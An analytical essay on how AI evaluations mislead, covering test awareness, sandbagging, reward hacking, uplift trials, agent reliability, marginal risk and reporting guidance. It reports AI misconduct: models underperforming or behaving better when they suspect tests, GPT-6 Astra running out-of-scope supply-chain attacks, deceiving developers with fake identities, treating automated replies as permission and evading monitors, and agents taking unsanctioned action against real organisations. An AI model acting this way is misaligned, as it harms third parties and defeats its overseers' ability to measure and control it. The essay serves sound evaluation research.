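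The effect is therefore at least partly causal, though the phrase "my ability to refuse" is close to an instruction. One of the five remarks about capabilities also produced slightly more refusals than the plain version. The study used requests chosen because they made the model suspicious. A second open model showed similar trends, but larger commercial models might not.

If the finding does generalise, a safeguard test that looks like a safety test will overstate how often the model refuses real users, which makes the case for release look stronger than it is. A test of a dangerous skill that looks like a safety test will have the same effect, because the model will decline tasks it could do and the test will understate its skill.

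Test awareness biases comparisons when one model is more aware than another. In Apollo's tests, 22.1% of GPT‑5.5's samples showed moderate or stronger stated awareness, against 17.3% for an early version of GPT‑5.4, so better recognition of tests could explain part of any improvement in conduct. Forkast reports that Apollo found stated awareness in 16% of GPT‑5.6 Sol's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT‑5.5. Sol may have suspected tests less often or only written down its suspicions less often.

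Evaluators can count refusals and rescore them, but they have no comparable way to correct a result for a model's awareness that it is being tested. They can run a test with and without an incentive to fail, read the model's reasoning, edit that reasoning as Apollo did, or suppress the internal signals associated with awareness. When Anthropic suppressed these signals in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Outside evaluators need unusually deep access for most of this work, and Apollo wants developers to provide it.

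Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested may not be enough. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen away from this awareness, the model still complied about 24 points more often when it suspected a capability test than when it suspected a safety test. If an evaluator reports only that awareness fell by half, readers can't tell whether the model became less suspicious of capability tests or of safety tests. Awareness may sometimes prevent any usable result. Ivanov notes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo cited strong awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 as a reason it couldn't properly evaluate that model's alignment.

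### The direction of each error

The table assumes that the evaluator has not corrected the flaw and that the concern is a dangerous system. "Uncertain" marks the cells where the direction of the error is unknown until someone examines the logs.

| Flaw | Capability estimate | Comparison | Safeguard result | Release judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals scored as failures | Too low | Biased against the system that refuses more | No error if the refusals are real; too strong if some are inability | Too favourable when the developer argues from inability |
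| Reward hacking scored as success | Too high | Biased towards the system that cheats more successfully | **Uncertain:** too weak if an attack fools the judge, too strong if the evaluator discards an agent's violations | **Uncertain:** too cautious about dangerous skills, too optimistic about useful ones |
| Contamination | Too high | **Uncertain:** biased towards the system that saw more answers, or too small a gap if both saw them | Too strong if the model has met the attacks before | **Uncertain:** too cautious about capability, too confident about safeguards |
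| Broken tasks | **Uncertain:** usually too low, but too high if the task leaks its answer | **Uncertain:** usually too small a gap, sometimes the wrong order | **Uncertain:** too strong if tools fail, too weak if the requests are harmless | **Uncertain:** too favourable if unsolvable tasks pass for inability |
| Sandbagging | Too low | Biased against the system that sandbags more | Too strong if the model gives deliberately poor answers after a successful attack | Too favourable |
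| Awareness without sandbagging | **Uncertain:** too low if the model suspects a safety test and refuses, otherwise perhaps unaffected | **Uncertain** for skill; biased towards the more aware system for conduct | Usually too strong | Too favourable |

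## Conclusions that do not carry over from one question to another

Even if an evaluator corrects all of these flaws, other people can still misuse her result. A sound finding about capability supports a conclusion about harm only with a further premise, which people tend to leave out because it seems obvious. That premise is often testable, and in a few cases somebody has tested it.

### From capability to real harm

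By 2025, the leading language models outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory biology. The conclusion that they would help an amateur make a dangerous virus follows from these results only if the amateur mainly lacks the kind of knowledge the tests cover, and can get it out of the model and use it at a laboratory bench.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience and were given eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.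 They had goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group the samples came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with access to models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

These figures don't show that the models were safe, because the comparison is based on only nine successes. The success rate with models could plausibly have been from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, it would have needed roughly 320 people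 in each group.

The partial results were slightly better for the group with access to models. More of them succeeded in growing cells (69% against 55%, just short of statistical significance), and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and at 21 of them a larger share of the group with models had got that far. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that access to models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

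The added-harm model needs the difference between two success rates, not their ratio. Starting from 6.6%, a ratio of 1.4 adds less than 3 percentage points, and a ratio of 2.62 adds nearly 11. With 500 attempts a year and no safeguards, the first would mean about 14 extra successes and the second about 53. Real attempts would have a different starting rate, which could well be lower because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and never required participants to combine the tasks into one project.

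The result is also weak evidence about later models. At the start, participants had models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT‑5 arrived only two weeks before the end. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, 40% of participants with access to them never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Better models, better interfaces or more practice could change any of this. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. The trial does show that, in 2025, high scores on biology benchmarks were poor evidence of a large advantage for novices. A claim about today's models would need a larger trial with those models, including some participants who have learned to use them well.

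When the system carries out the attack itself, the argument no longer involves the amateur and rests on other premises. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT‑6 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Astra both solved the range in every completed run, while GPT‑5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT‑6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

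A reader who concludes that the model could do the same to a real company is assuming that nobody there would notice. Zero Energy, the simulated company, had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond to an attack. A router error also let the models reach internal services without breaking in from outside. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this access as "a position of assumed compromise".

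Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that AISI regards the results as the models' minimum capabilities. It is therefore reasonable to draw the narrower conclusion that GPT‑6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, could probably take over some real networks once inside them. AISI plans to test the next version of the range from starting points both inside and outside the network. A test against human defenders would supply most of the evidence still missing.

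### From capability to dependable use

A company whose agent completes 90% of its test tasks may decide to let it work unsupervised. This assumes that the agent will succeed on the same tasks tomorrow, that rewording a request won't make it fail, and that its mistakes will be small or easy to spot.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured these properties separately from accuracy. The first version of this Princeton study covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, as the *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) by Princeton researchers describes, and the current version covers 15 models. The tests were GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant, and 26 of the airline tasks from τ-bench that an earlier review had found free of errors. Twelve measures cover four properties:

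- *Consistency* is whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness* is whether it still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
- *Safety*, in the narrow sense used here, is how often it breaks the rules of the task and how serious the violations are.

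The team ran each task five times. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five on every task scores 0.6², or 0.36. An agent that solves the same 80% of the tasks every time has the same accuracy but scores 1. Its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give them to someone else. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

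Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Many agents could solve a task but not every time, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with deliberately induced tool failures, but some did noticeably worse when an instruction was reworded.

Recent models are better *calibrated*, meaning that their reported confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But a model that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence still does not help a user decide which answers to check. On GAIA, recent models had not clearly improved at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

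The finding about consistency is solid for these tasks, but the broader claim that reliability has barely improved depends partly on how the scores were averaged. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, which left the overall score less room to rise. Rabanser and colleagues also deliberately left safety out of the overall score, so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster, but safety is where the newest models did much better. They used one harness per benchmark, and their newest models, such as GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than GPT‑6 Astra.

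The 90% figure may be good enough if an employee checks everything the agent does. To decide whether the agent can work alone, the company would need repeated runs on its own tasks and a record of how bad the failures were. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and that systems which act on the outside world need tests of how well they recover.

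*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) argues that no measure of behaviour is enough to show that an agent is ready for production. Its "ProofAgent Index" combines four scores out of 100: the agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and tools (its "context"), evidence that it complies with the relevant rules, and the organisation's arrangements for approving, monitoring and withdrawing it. The index is the geometric mean of the four, so one low score pulls it down sharply. A serious defect also caps the result below the level needed for release.

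The general point is right, but the experiment adds little support for it. It used twelve configurations, which combined three models, two fields (healthcare and finance) and either a poor or a good context. Bousetouane calculated the index from 25 turns of conversation per configuration, then used ten new turns as an exam, which four configurations passed and eight failed. The index had an AUC of 0.98, which means that the failing configuration had the lower score in about 98% of the 32 possible pairs of one failing and one passing configuration, with ties counting as half.

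The paper gives the scores for all twelve configurations, so it is possible to repeat the calculation, and the results differ from the published ones:

| Predictor | Published AUC | AUC recalculated from the published scores |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour score alone | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Context score alone | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Plain average of the four scores | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Index without the cap | 0.97 | 0.98 |
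| Index with the cap | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Every configuration that passed the exam had a behaviour score of at least 96, and none that failed scored above 53. The behaviour score alone therefore predicted the exam result perfectly, which is the opposite of what the paper claims. The cap made no difference, because every configuration with a serious defect already scored below it. Of the three configurations rated "ready with caveats" on the index, two failed the exam.

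The exam was itself a test of behaviour, with traps from the same software, so it couldn't have shown whether good approval and monitoring arrangements prevent harm in production. Bousetouane created the index and is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose software calculates it. A separate analysis of 10,000 turns is more informative, though it covers the same twelve configurations. Agents built on the strongest model failed 49% of turns with a poor context and 0.8% with a good one. This is good evidence that a score for one configuration may not hold for another built on the same model. To support the larger claim, someone would have to follow many agents after release and check whether the index is better than a behaviour test at predicting which ones cause harm.

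### From a test without safeguards to the released product

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, after AISI published the Zero Energy results, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the product has stricter safeguards. That is a fair objection to the assumption that the public can buy what AISI tested, but the difference between the two versions doesn't by itself show how well the safeguards would have stopped the attack.

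The same problem arises with a test of what GPT‑6 Astra does without being asked. In a *supply-chain attack*, the attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. Before Astra's release, AISI gave it a simulated security exercise with its cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT‑5.6 Sol and zero for GPT‑5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

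These results show that the model can carry out such an attack in a simulation, and that it sometimes does so without being asked. The rates are harder to interpret because they count completed attacks, which combines how often a model tries with how often it succeeds. GPT‑5.5 may have scored zero because it stayed within its instructions or because it wasn't skilled enough to finish.

The test set-up mattered too. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra proposed the attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, where a real user might have refused. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. But unclear instructions can't fully explain the attacks, because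 Astra still occasionally completed one after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems.

AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have recognised the simulation. This could bias the result in either direction, since a model might attack more freely if it believes nothing is real, or behave better if it suspects a test. An accident two months earlier suggests that such behaviour isn't confined to simulations. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs, according to its incident report, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT‑5.6 Sol, with its classifiers off, took the other two. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, neither model was on sale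 in the configuration AISI used.

None of this shows how often the released Astra would complete such an attack. The 29.2% would fall to about 1.5% if its classifiers stopped 95% of the attacks, and to about 15% if they stopped half. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but that doesn't show how often they succeed.

Adding a filter shouldn't make a model attack more often, so 29.2% is a reasonable upper estimate for the same version on the same exercise with its classifiers on. It isn't an upper estimate for other exercises or a forecast for ordinary customers, most of whom never give the model a hacking task. To learn about the product, AISI would have to repeat the exercise on the released version with all its safeguards on, and record how far each attack got before something stopped it.

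### From one protected configuration to another

Applying a conclusion about a protected system to a less protected one is much riskier. In its announcement of 1 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that, based on retrospective testing, it believed its July production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The agents responsible were running an internal cyber evaluation, so the claim implies that the evaluation ran without those safeguards.

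The claim may well be true, and it would reassure a customer worried that the public product could have done the same thing. But it is not evidence that OpenAI could control its models during its own tests, where the break-in happened. That conclusion would hold only if the company ran the same protections, or equally strong ones, wherever its models can act.

Evidence that a model's safeguards work is an especially poor guide to whether testing the model is safe, because evaluators switch safeguards off to measure capability and then give the model the most dangerous tasks they have. AISI's accident in July happened in this kind of setting. A developer therefore needs separate protection for its test environment, such as isolation from the internet, and separate evidence that this protection works.

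Retrospective testing can't show how an attacker would have responded to being blocked. Suppose a company replays the record of a break-in through its filters, and they flag the tenth action. The filters would have interrupted the attack at that point, but a live agent might then have tried something else, which the filters might or might not have caught. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how it did its test, so it may have accounted for this.

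The same announcement does include a test of what a model does when blocked, with each task beginning just after an automatic reviewer had rejected one of the model's actions. The model could stop, look for a safer alternative, retry a similar command or exploit a weakness to get around the reviewer, and OpenAI counted the last two as failures. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. This is useful evidence about Astra in office-type work, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident were different models doing a different task.

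Even two products with the same monitor can give different protection. When OpenAI's monitor flags an action by Astra in ChatGPT or Codex, it may prompt the user to review the action before the model continues. In the API, the service developers use to build their own software, the task stops. A test in the API would therefore not show how often ChatGPT users approve actions they should have refused.

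### From "safer than its predecessor" to safe

A comparison can show that a new model behaves better than the old one without showing that either is safe. To conclude that the new model is safe, a developer also has to show that the old model's risk was acceptable, that the comparison covers the ways the new model could do harm, and that any gain in capability doesn't make its remaining misbehaviour worse.

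OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Its evidence included the bait test and the simulation with its own coding tasks, and Astra did better than Sol in both. But Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's supply-chain test. OpenAI and AISI could both be right, because their tests covered different kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI had built its bait test from the Hugging Face incident and had used lessons from that incident to improve Astra's safeguards, so it was best prepared for that kind of misbehaviour. AISI concluded that finding failures no earlier model has shown remains an open problem.

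A new model can attempt harmful attacks less often than an old one and still do more damage if a larger share of its attempts succeed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on the easier tasks in its test of attacks against real software, the success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an old model and a new one succeed at these rates, and that the old model attempts two harmful attacks in every million tasks while the new one attempts one. The old model would complete 0.28 attacks per million tasks and the new one 0.63, more than twice as many.

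Detection also matters, because OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. If a new model attempts fewer harmful actions but hides more of them, the number that nobody stops can still rise.

"Safer than Sol" is a reasonable summary of most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it isn't a conclusion about total risk. To judge that risk, OpenAI would need to estimate how often each model attempts serious harm, how often it succeeds and how often monitoring stops it, across a range of situations that OpenAI hadn't trained the model to handle. It would also need to compare the result with a limit that doesn't depend on Sol.

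### From "no worse than what is available" to harmless

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds, given what people can already do with existing systems. It matters most for open-weight models, which a developer can't recall. If an equally capable model is already free to download, refusing to publish another one doesn't reduce what a criminal can do.

OpenAI used a marginal-risk argument when it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions about the larger model. The first is whether attackers could train it to reach OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second is whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Only the second question is about marginal risk, while a negative answer to the first would support an argument from inability.

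In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI acted as a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained an open-weight model to be as dangerous as they could, which they call *malicious fine-tuning*. They rewarded it for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it on specialist data with access to a web browser, and for cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

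On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the public model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts. A developer that tested only the public version could easily have mistaken its refusals for inability.

Even so, the fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. On most of these tests, some other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Further training made little difference in cybersecurity, and the model failed every cyber range exercise unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier.

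This is a good version of the argument because the main bias works against the developer. The team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open models, which would probably also have become more dangerous with the same treatment. The comparison therefore tends to exaggerate how much risk gpt-oss added. But the team admits that it may not have drawn out everything gpt-oss could do, and most of the biology tests were harmless substitutes for the real tasks. Test scores also don't measure the risk a model can add by being cheaper to run or easier to retrain than its rivals.

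A less reassuring result was that gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models on a new test of troubleshooting laboratory work, even without malicious fine-tuning. Scoring below o3 helps to show that gpt-oss was under the High threshold, but it doesn't show that people already had the abilities gpt-oss offered. OpenAI kept o3's weights private and put safeguards around it, so an open model with the same ability would give that ability to people who couldn't have got it from o3.

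The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases add up. Each published model becomes part of what is already available, and the next developer compares its own model with that. Suppose each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by half a percentage point over the best one before it. With 500 attempts a year, each release adds only 2.5 successes, and most tests couldn't detect so small a change. After ten releases, there are 25 more successes a year than at the start, although every developer could truthfully report that its model was hardly more dangerous than those already available.

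Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical capability without any single large step, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A developer that relied on marginal risk alone would have no point at which to stop. OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss included an absolute test, since the model also had to stay below the High threshold.

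A developer can strengthen the argument that its model adds little risk by fine-tuning the rival models too, and by deciding in advance how large an increase in risk it would accept, then showing that the true increase is very probably smaller. It can also compare its model with what was available on a fixed date, so that the baseline doesn't rise with every release. But a fixed baseline could lead a developer to hold back a model when another company has already published a more dangerous one, which would give up the model's benefits and prevent little harm. Marginal risk is therefore a fair way to judge what one company's release adds, but a government that wants to limit the total risk has to set a ceiling for the whole industry, because no single developer controls the total.

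## Designing and reporting tests so that the claim matches the evidence

One programme of tests can answer several questions if the evaluator deliberately changes the configuration and reports each result separately. In this invented example, she gives systems A and B the same 100 harmful tasks, all attacks on simulated computer networks. Each system gets one attempt at each task, with a limit of 50 million tokens, and a program checks whether the attack worked. She used a separate set of tasks to choose the best harness for each system. A tester with some training in network security plays the attacker. The tester has one paid account per system and two days to look for a way past each system's safeguards.

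| Configuration | A completes | B completes | Question the row answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared harness, safeguards off | 42% | 47% | Which model does better when only the model changes? |
| Each system's best harness, safeguards off | 71% | 55% | What can each system do when somebody makes a serious effort? |
| Released configuration, plain requests | 2% | 9% | How much harmful work will the product do for anyone who asks? |
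| Released configuration, defined attacker | 30% | 12% | How much can this attacker get out of the product? |

The order reverses with every row, so someone who wanted to show that either A or B was the more dangerous system could pick a row that seemed to prove it.

In the shared harness, the systems differ by only 5 tasks. Even if B completed all of the 42 tasks A completed and 5 more, the difference could easily be luck, since five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way about 6% of the time.

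When each system has its best harness, A leads by 16 points, though both scores are still lower bounds on what the systems can do. Switching from the shared harness to its best one adds 29 points to A's score and only 8 to B's, so an evaluator who used only the shared harness would have badly underestimated A.

B will do nine of the tasks for anyone who plainly asks. Its developer should fix those failures first, since exploiting them takes no skill. But A's lower figure on plain requests doesn't mean that its safeguards are stronger, because the attacker raised A's figure from 2% to 30% and B's only from 9% to 12%.

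### Changing one thing at a time

The attacker completed 30 tasks with A, which is 42% of the 71 that A completed in its best harness without safeguards. With B he completed 12, or 22% of B's 55. The tests with safeguards also used a different harness, because the product's own replaced the one that the evaluator had chosen for these tasks. The percentages therefore don't establish that B's safeguards are about twice as good as A's.

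To separate the two effects, she needs a fifth configuration, in which the same tester uses the same products with the safeguards off. If he then completes 60 tasks with A and 20 with B, the safeguards prevented half of what he could have done with A and 40% of what he could have done with B, so B's safeguards are no better than A's. The attacker's low score with B would come mostly from a harness poorly suited to these tasks, and B's developer could lose that advantage by improving the product.

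### Why no row decides release

Suppose A's developer plans to sell only to 50 vetted security firms and expects one serious attempt at misuse every two years, while B's developer plans to sell to the public and expects 500 attempts a year. If real attempts succeed about as often as the attacker's did, A would be involved in 0.15 successful attacks a year and B in 60, so A would do far less harm even though it did worse against the attacker.

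Some of those attacks would have happened anyway. If attackers can already complete 10% of such tasks with other tools, B adds 10 successes a year, not 60.

The number of attempts also matters. B's 12% comes from one attempt at each task. With ten independent attempts at each, the share of tasks solved at least once could be anywhere from 12% to about 72%, depending on how the chance of success varies across tasks.

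The percentages also give every task equal weight. The 12 tasks the attacker completed with B might include shutting down a hospital's network, while the 30 he completed with A might be mostly minor data thefts. A developer needs evidence about users, attempts and harm before it can use any row to make its decision.

### What a report has to state

The table lists what a reader needs to know to check a claim against its evidence. The right-hand column gives each item for the test with the attacker.

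| Item | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|
| Claim | How much this attacker can get out of each released product |
| Tasks | 100 simulated network attacks, chosen before the test; a program checks success |
| Exact configuration | Model version, reasoning setting, tools, provider and date of the test, for each product |
| Safeguards | All on except account bans, which both developers suspended so that the tester could continue |
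| Harness | Each product's own, unmodified |
| Budget | One attempt and 50 million tokens per task; two days of the tester's time per product |
| Elicitation | The tester's training, the kinds of attack he tried, and which ones he dropped |
| Validity checks | Two people read the transcripts of all 42 successes and of 40 failures, looking for cheating, faults and signs that the model suspected a test |
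| Uncertainty | A alone completed 22 tasks and B alone 4, a difference of 18 ± 9 points |
| Conclusions not supported | Resistance to attackers with more time or skill; how well account bans work; readiness for release |

Evaluators are most likely to leave out the last item, because no software produces it and it makes their work look less important. Yet it does the most to prevent misuse of the result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the specific settings of a test.

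CAISI's report on GLM‑5.2 is a good example of how to report the answers to different questions separately. It covers overall capabilities, cyber capabilities, agent security and safeguards in their own sections. At the start, it identifies which results are CAISI's own and says that others come from the developer.

### What the guidance documents ask for

Several organisations published reporting guidance in 2026. They agree on most of the basic items but wrote for different kinds of test.

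OpenAI asks evaluators to report the claim, the content of the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. Its budget item, the most detailed in these documents, covers turns, tokens, retries, elapsed time, cost and, where it applies, the expected cost per success. OpenAI also wants evaluators to explain how confirmed cases of cheating or refusal affected the score. The list omits the evaluator's interests and the margin of error, so an evaluator could follow it completely and still report a 5-point lead as real when it might be due to chance.

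In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) asks evaluators to report at least five things: the test's intent, its method, the system's specifications, the limits on interpretation, and any conflict of interest. Under intent, it wants them to identify the kind of use the test represents, such as a typical customer asking one question or someone trying to force an answer with hundreds of rewordings. That would help a reader distinguish the plain requests in the worked example from the attacker's.

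ISED proposes including a confidence interval in almost every evaluation. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 may not be any better. This is good advice, but checking whether two intervals overlap isn't a reliable general test of whether two models differ. In the worked example, the intervals for the best harnesses overlap, at about 61% to 79% for A and 45% to 64% for B. But the difference is 16 ± 13 points, which excludes zero, even if the evaluator treats the two sets of results as independent. She should report the interval for the difference itself, calculated from the paired results.

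One of the three parts of NIST's draft AI 800‑2, which covers automated benchmarks, is about analysing and reporting results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST advises evaluators to qualify their claims, avoid generalising beyond what a benchmark is meant to cover, and document whether the benchmark measures the target directly or only by proxy. The comment period closed on 31 March 2026, and no final version appears to have replaced the draft by late November.

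In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft to produce what AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as the Network's first guidance document of this kind. The guidance is the strongest of the four on record-keeping. The Network wants evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and any model used as a judge, label each run as a trial or a final test, and record which settings they tried and discarded. These records let an outsider see whether a reported result came from the only run or was the best of many.

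The Network also recommends *preregistration*, which means writing down and approving a test plan before collecting data, so nobody can pick the most convenient row afterwards.

The Network's document doesn't cover safeguard tests, propensity evaluations, uplift studies or the interpretation of results. So it applies well to the two rows with safeguards off, provided the tasks aren't long agent tasks, but hardly at all to the rows on the released products.

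NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published in August, sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The organisation puts its system through "Events", using "Tools", to produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. The framework is meant to help organisations measure the real-world effects of many kinds of AI, from simple statistical models to agents. This makes it more useful than a benchmark checklist for planning a whole assessment. But because each organisation designs its own assessment, two assessments made with the framework may not be comparable. In August, NIST was still asking how people define and use the four TEVV terms, and the comment period ended on 6 October.

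On 24 November, NIST released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments due by 22 February. "SI" presumably stands for super intelligence, which NIST's website now lists as a topic. Guidance on uplift would help, since the worked example can't measure it without a row that compares people who have the system with people who don't.

Most of this guidance is voluntary, and three of the NIST documents are drafts. However, the Network notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer that has signed the Code therefore has a reason to keep the records that the voluntary documents describe.

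### What published results leave out

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how far published results fall short by checking what information came with each of about 102,000 scores. The scores covered 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and were reported by 30 organisations.

When the results were grouped by model, benchmark and type of score, 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one item from a short list of settings needed to repeat the test. The maximum number of tokens was missing from 95.6% of the groups, and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of agents, the list also included the evaluation plan and its limits, and both were always missing. In 180 cases where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' contained 16.6% of them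 on average.

Documentation of the benchmarks was thin too. The team looked for 28 pieces of information, including the benchmark's goals, intended uses and known limitations. The median benchmark had three of them (10.7%). None had a link to a preregistered plan.

Few results had any independent check. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Of 181 groups of results where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 had scores that differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. Results that only the developer had reported were most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

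The team assembled the database largely automatically, so these figures probably exaggerate how much developers fail to disclose. A setting reported in a long PDF may be missing from the database. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation card, so the median benchmark has none, and its makers may have published more than the database contains. The 5% threshold also ignores chance, which alone can easily make two runs of a 100-question test differ by more than that.

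The main finding holds despite these objections. Most readers start from a leaderboard or a table of scores, which usually omits the conditions that produced each score. Even the name of a benchmark can be too vague. Reuel and colleagues trace a reported score of 99.4% for GPT‑5 on "MATH" to its accuracy on the advanced mathematics part of MATH‑500, one of a family of related tests.

The list of essential settings is also much too short for a safeguard test. A report could include every item on it and still leave out who the attacker was and which safeguards were on.

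### One sentence rewritten as four claims

Suppose B's developer announces: "Independent testing shows that system B is safer than system A and ready for release." The worked example supports four narrower claims, provided that the developer also has the evidence about customers that the last one mentions:

1. **Capability.** "With its best harness, no safeguards and up to 50 million tokens per task, B completed 55 of 100 simulated network attacks at the first attempt. With more effort it might complete more."
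2. **Comparison.** "With safeguards off and the same harness for both, B completed 47 of the tasks and A completed 42. The difference is too small to show which model is better at them."
3. **Safeguards.** "A tester with some security training, one paid account and two days completed 12 tasks with the released version of B and 30 with the released version of A. In response to plain requests, B completed more than A, 9 against 2. We did not test attackers with more skill or time."
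4. **Release.** "We judge this version of B ready for 200 vetted security firms, from which we expect no more than one serious attempt at misuse a year. We have not made that judgement about the public."

Only the third claim supports the word "safer", and only for one kind of attacker. A developer might be tempted to leave out the result for plain requests, but that would mislead readers even if every reported number were accurate. The fourth claim uses the other three but doesn't follow from them, because it also depends on the developer's estimate of misuse. The developer has to defend that estimate separately, and outsiders can challenge it without disputing the test results.

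### Expense

Testing two systems on 100 tasks in all four of the example's configurations takes 800 runs. If each run costs about $10, AISI's average for cyber tasks with this token limit, the total is about $8,000. With five attempts at each task, it rises to about $40,000, not including pay for the attacker and the people who read the transcripts. A large developer can easily afford this, but a small outside evaluator may not be able to.

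The International Network acknowledges the problem but does not solve it. It is still unclear which practices an evaluator should put first when money is short, and whether a cheaper version that uses less computing counts as good practice.

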